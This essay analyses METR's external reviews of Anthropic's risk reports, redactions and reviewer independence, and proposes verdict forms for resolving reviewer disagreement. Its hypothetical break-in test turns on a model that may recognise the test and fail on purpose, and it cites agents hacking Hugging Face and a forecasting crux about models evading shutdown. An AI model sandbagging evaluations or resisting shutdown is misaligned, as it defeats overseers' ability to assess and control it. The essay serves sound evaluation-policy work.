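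A reader who took the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as her own range of belief would see a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Based on the index alone, "plausible" is therefore more accurate than "not yet" or "already". METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Using both, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

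The baseline is also debatable. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may be different. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes the later speed-up look larger. If AI was already helping during the baseline period, the baseline would be too fast and the speed-up would look too small.

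Readers can also disagree about how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI's share would be 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. On a strict reading, AI's own contribution must double the pace, so the total would have to reach 2.25 times. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason, which METR's central estimate roughly satisfies. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by rewording the policy, without collecting more data.

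Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers' own work would have to become to produce a doubling. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If each had supplied half the earlier growth and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of growth. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, she arrives at about ten times.

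Cotra notes that this fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster. The agreement adds little support, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence and they share the February survey's weakness. Squaring an uncertain number also makes it much more uncertain, and Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

Anthropic's statement of 10 November left open who had been right about its current models. The threshold counts progress that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has met the threshold, but a reader who knew only that would not know that they may still disagree about how much its current models have sped up research.

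An early-warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger is high, so METR could think the July models had plausibly crossed it and still agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low.

### What the redactions hid

METR's access and Anthropic's control over what it could publish changed from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
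|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The public report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| October, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| November, pace of research | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

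Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's argument about misalignment as written, but had not received the wider access that the company later announced for independent evaluators. METR had that kind of access in November, which gave it much more evidence Anthropic did not want to publish.

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind them. According to Cotra, the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that it also included an analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers can see METR's answers to both questions but can't check its reasoning, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

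Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged on social media that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

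This reason deserves more weight than ordinary commercial secrecy, because someone who thinks AI progress is dangerously fast should not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and would hide the same training methods. It might also hide information that would embarrass it without helping a rival, which concern about the pace of AI progress would not justify. An outsider who has seen the redacted text is in the best position to say whether it included any such information.

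METR negotiated terms that preserve some of this information. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. STREAM allows this kind of attestation for dangerous details. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR had both the full and redacted drafts of the pilot report, so it could compare them.

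An attestation is most useful when the reviewer states how much the unpublished evidence changed its conclusions. METR came close to this in its May review, stating that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the published evidence alone. Readers can then decide how much to trust METR's judgment of the unpublished evidence. They also risk counting the same evidence twice. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he and METR had seen much of the same internal data, so his agreement is only weak evidence that METR interpreted that data correctly.

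METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it. If the hidden evidence had been a simple count, such as 0 successes in 60 attempts, an honest reviewer's account would have been almost as useful as the record itself. Because the evidence was ambiguous, another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside the two organisations can check whether that is so.

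Internal data can cast doubt on an interpretation that public data leaves open. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's models, some of which the company had not released. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there had been a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared and no lasting change in the pace. The data points for the internal models, which METR was able to publish, make that much harder to argue.

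### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) argues that outside evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its scientific judgement. Like Greenblatt, she puts producing evidence ahead of checking a company's argument. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should form their own hypotheses and look for ways to test them.

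She sees three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which is difficult in private because competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing. Scientists outside the companies could join the discussion about safety standards. Their incentives would be different, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they gain much less from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

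Of the three benefits, the first is the weakest for METR's November assessment. Rivals should copy a better way to monitor models, but Anthropic says it is trying to keep them from learning a faster way to train models. The other two benefits still apply. If the hidden evidence had been published, an outside scientist might have noticed a slow baseline or a badly chosen index in it, as readers could with the public figures, and readers could have compared METR's judgement with their own.

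Cotra accepts that evaluators will never publish everything, because companies have secrets to protect and evaluators have limited time. For example, when METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks METR still published enough that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as her own. The November assessment did not give readers enough information for that.

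### Whether METR is independent

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes METR as an "independent monitoring group". Sceptics have reasons to question "independent". METR says on its website that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that they have given it access to models and free tokens. It needs their cooperation for much of its work, so a harsh review could lead a company to refuse the next one. In the November assessment, Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

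METR can answer some of the doubts about its independence from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and used most of the free tokens to analyse data. Brinsa writes that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. The reviews are better evidence than these assurances, because they contain criticism that a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out. In May METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and in November it disputed Anthropic's public account of the company's own progress.

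Those criticisms would be more reassuring if Anthropic had never held a veto. When a company can block a review, readers see only the reviews it allows, much as doctors saw mostly the antidepressant trials that had gone well. The May terms partly addressed this because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people would have known to ask why, as they do when a registered trial has no results. METR also said in May that it wanted to limit future companies' control to redactions, and in November it described only a right to redact.

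METR's free tokens and lack of payment matter less than who decides what it may see and publish. Even if METR were impartial, it could reach the wrong conclusion if Anthropic refused a request for information that would have changed its mind. A public body with legal powers would not depend on the company's permission in the same way. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get it, but he also endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators might have to keep much of what they received secret, so most readers would still depend on somebody else's summary, though Anthropic would no longer choose who wrote it.

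## How to record disagreement so that it can be resolved

METR's ratings show where it disagrees with Anthropic about the evidence, but not whether it would have made a different decision. A reviewer who wants to give a verdict can add one more file to the record and interpretations for the break-in test. Reviewer 2, who refused to release Model X after it failed all 60 attempts, might write:

```
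verdict_on: release Model X to the public for one year
signed: Reviewer 2
findings: break-in-test-01   (checksum 91c2)
interpretation: as signed by Reviewer 1
harm: a break-in costing over $1 billion
chance_before_test: 5%
risk_estimate: 0.55%
acceptance_threshold: 0.1%   (set before the test)
verdict: refuse
would_change_if: a new, independent test has a likelihood
                 ratio of 0.18 or less
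```

The first line of the form limits the verdict to one decision. If the laboratory proposed a trial with a few vetted customers instead, the reviewer would fill in another form. The last line should describe something people could observe. A reviewer who would refuse whatever the tests showed should write "nothing" there, so that the laboratory doesn't waste money trying to persuade her with more tests.

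Some reviewers can't defend a single figure for the risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends alternatives to a single probability for such cases. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A reviewer can likewise give a lower and an upper figure for Model X's risk. If her threshold lies between them, she might refuse only because she knows too little, and better evidence might answer that objection.

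Reviewers should fill in the form before they read anyone else's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that, to reduce bias, reviewers estimate the remaining risk before they read the developer's estimate. Reviewers who later change their minds can add a second form and keep the first.

### Comparing two forms

To find the source of a disagreement, a reader looks for the lines that differ, copies one reviewer's entry into the other's form, and recalculates. If the verdict changes, that line is a crux. For example, if Reviewer 4 used Reviewer 1's figure for how often a dangerous model would fail all 60 attempts, her estimate would drop from 2.7% to 0.55% and she would approve. The only crux between Reviewers 1 and 2 is the threshold.

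Reviewers can resolve a disagreement only if they record their reasons. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, describes a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities that included predictions from professional forecasters. The forecasters disagreed substantially on every hypothetical question, but the paper listed only a few cruxes.

### What another test is worth

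Suppose the laboratory can run a second test on a different practice network. A dangerous model that tried its best would fail every attempt with probability 0.19, and a harmless one with probability 0.95, so another complete failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The table shows what each reviewer would conclude from each result, starting from her estimates after the first test.

| Reviewer | Now | If the model fails again | If it succeeds at least once |
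|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55%, approve | 0.11%, approve | 8.2%, refuse |
| 2 | 0.55%, refuse | 0.11%, refuse | 8.2%, refuse |
| 3 | 2.6%, refuse | 0.52%, approve | 30%, refuse |
| 4 | 2.7%, refuse | 2.6%, refuse | 4.7%, refuse |

A second failure would persuade Reviewer 3. Reviewer 2 would still refuse, because 0.11% is just above her threshold of 0.1%. Reviewer 4's estimate would hardly change, because she thinks a dangerous model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the second too.

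After a second failure, Reviewer 3 would approve the model even though she thinks it is almost five times as likely to be dangerous as Reviewer 2 does. Their forms differ in the prior and the threshold. Swapping the thresholds would reverse both verdicts, but swapping the priors would change neither, so arguing about how dangerous such models usually are would not bring the reviewers closer to a joint decision.

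The expected value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by seeing a result before she decides. If no possible result would change her decision, the test is worth nothing to her. Suppose releasing a harmless model is worth $20 million. Reviewer 3 would then put the loss from a dangerous release at 99 times that, or $1.98 billion. Without the test she refuses and gains nothing. With it, she releases the model only if it fails again:

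- There is a 92.6% chance that the model is harmless and fails, which adds $18.5 million on average.
- There is a 0.49% chance that it is dangerous and fails, which subtracts $9.6 million on average.

She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $8.9 million for the test, less the cost of the delay. The same calculation gives $7.8 million for Reviewer 1. She already approves of the release, but a success would stop her from making an expensive mistake. The test is worth nothing to Reviewers 2 and 4.

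The second test would be worth about $8.3 million to Reviewer 4 if the testers could disguise it well enough that a dangerous model would try to succeed. If the model then failed, her estimate would fall to 0.55% and she would approve. Reviewer 2 might still want the test as the first of a series, because two more failures with a ratio of 0.2 each would lower her estimate to about 0.02%. So before paying for a test, a laboratory should ask whose decision the test is meant to inform and whether it plans to run more than one.

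### When many people analyse the same data

The four reviewers calculate perfectly, but real experts may analyse the same evidence differently. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates for darker-skinned players ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses explained much of the variation.

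When the teams compared methods, one team's leader noticed that some teams might have found no effect because they had adjusted for a player's club and league. This adjustment was questionable, because the records gave each player's club at a single date but counted red cards from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these factors to repeat their analyses without them, then let them choose which version to keep. In effect, the organisers found a line that differed between the forms and tested whether it explained the disagreement.

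The team leaders also rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they thought the effect was. The standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.20 when they submitted their final analyses to 0.70 after the group discussion. This is encouraging, but no comparison group skipped the discussion, so the leaders may have converged because of the arguments, because they had seen 29 results instead of one, or because they wanted to agree.

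In a larger study, described in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, Botvinik-Nezer and co-authors (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. According to *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, no two teams prepared and analysed the data in the same way. The amount of agreement, which *The Failure of Blobology* calls surprisingly small, depended on the question. About 84% of teams answered yes to one question and 6% to each of two others, so most teams agreed on those three. On a more divided question, 37% answered yes, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed nearly half the time.

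Researchers may have chosen these datasets because they expected disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) reported a broader test in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. In that test, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an inconclusive result 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. Analysts unanimously confirmed the original claim in only 34 of the studies.

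Conclusions from experiments held up better than conclusions from observational data, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. If so, reviewers should usually agree on a count of successful break-ins, but they are more likely to disagree about how many criminals would use the model, because that estimate involves many more choices.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists' agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to treatment, but one put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person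 engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture.

Three psychiatrists are enough to show that experts with similar training can disagree systematically, but too few to show how common each approach is. A low score could mean that a psychiatrist expected an answer to cause harm, or that she would tolerate less risk than her colleagues. Recording the risk estimate and the threshold for acceptable risk on separate lines would help readers tell which.

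### Eight weeks of argument

Disagreements about harms that have never happened are even harder to resolve. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) by 2100. Nine of these sceptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, and two were specialists. The other eleven were specialists who were worried about AI.

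Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

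The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer would be expected to change one person's estimate, and to narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

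Even so, learning the answer would not narrow the disagreement much. In a typical pair, the estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If METR did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Taking account of how likely each answer was, the pair could expect the gap to shrink by only about 5%.

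Many other questions mattered to only one side. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. Some popular topics mattered to neither side, such as whether the US government will require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if it did.

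These measures count changes in belief, which may not change decisions. A second failed break-in test would cut Reviewer 2's estimate to a fifth, but she would still refuse. People with very different estimates can also want the same decision. One participant argued that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". If most of the sceptics felt that way, the two groups might have agreed on much of the policy despite their different forecasts. A verdict form would show such agreement because it asks for a threshold as well as an estimate.

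The project involved only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, and its main question will take decades to settle. Reviewers of a break-in test are answering a narrower question and can run another test next week, so they are more likely to reach agreement, although nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Thresholds as targets

If a company knows what result would change a reviewer's verdict, it can look for ways to produce it. Suppose the laboratory secretly runs five independent versions of the second test and reports only one that the model failed. A dangerous model that tried its best would fail at least one of the five with probability 0.65, and a harmless one almost certainly would. The reported failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65 instead of 0.2. If Reviewer 3 knew this, her estimate would be 1.7%, and she would still refuse. An automatic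 log of every run, kept by someone outside the company, would make such selective reporting much harder.

A reviewer who wants to block a release could also cheat by waiting for the results and then choosing a threshold just below her risk estimate. One remedy is for each reviewer to write her threshold in a file before the tests, publish only the file's checksum, and reveal the file once the results are in. The file should include some random text, or the company could work out the threshold by calculating the checksums for a few hundred likely values. The company's own threshold should be public from the start, because people who would bear the risk need a chance to object to it.

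Sealing thresholds before the results are known would stop people from adjusting them to fit the results, but it would not make people agree. Silberzahn and colleagues similarly note that registering analyses in advance would not have prevented the variation between their 29 teams. There seem to be no studies of whether sealed thresholds improve decisions about AI.

### Choosing the kindest reviewer

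A company can also ask several people for verdicts and quote the most favourable. After the first test, it could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had approved Model X, without mentioning the three who refused.

The reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues suggest that a company could easily shop for a reviewer who reaches the verdict it wants. In 66 of the 100 studies, at least one analyst did not confirm the original claim, and most of the dissenting analysts found no effect or an inconclusive result. A company would welcome either result if the original claim were that its model helps people build weapons. No interested party chose those analysts, so the study shows that reviewer-shopping is possible, but not that companies do it.

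The form gives some protection against a company that picks a favorable reviewer. If the company publishes only Reviewer 1's form, a reader who accepts a risk of no more than 0.1% can still see the 0.55% estimate and reject the release. The company therefore gains little by finding a reviewer who accepts a high risk. It gains more by finding one who always assumes that models perform as well as they can in tests, because readers may not know that other experts dispute this assumption.

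To prevent this, somebody other than the company could choose the reviewers. Failing that, the company could name them before they start and promise to publish every form, so that readers would notice if one was missing. It should also state beforehand how it will use the verdicts. Giving every reviewer a veto would give the company a reason not to invite strict ones, and deciding by majority would let it ignore them. A better rule would require whoever makes the decision to publish an answer to each refusal.

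### Averages and minority opinions

Averaging the reviewers' estimates would hide most of the information in the forms. If the model could recognise the second test and failed again, the four estimates would average about 0.8%. The company could report that this was below the 1% threshold most of its reviewers used, although two of the four would still refuse. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a similar reason and recommend training methods that preserve experts' disagreements.

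STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example of a safety team split over a "Medium Risk" rating. The laboratory asks three outside experts to review both positions. They support the rating by two to one, but consider the minority's concerns technically sound. The chief executive keeps the rating, but brings forward the next evaluation and adds monitoring for certain kinds of request. The example shows how a company can act on an objection without accepting the objector's verdict, though an invented case is not evidence that publishing minority opinions leads to safer decisions. In the break-in example, the laboratory could limit Model X to a few vetted customers while its testers built a network that the model was less likely to recognise as a test. That might satisfy Reviewer 4, but Reviewer 2 would still want stronger evidence before a public release.
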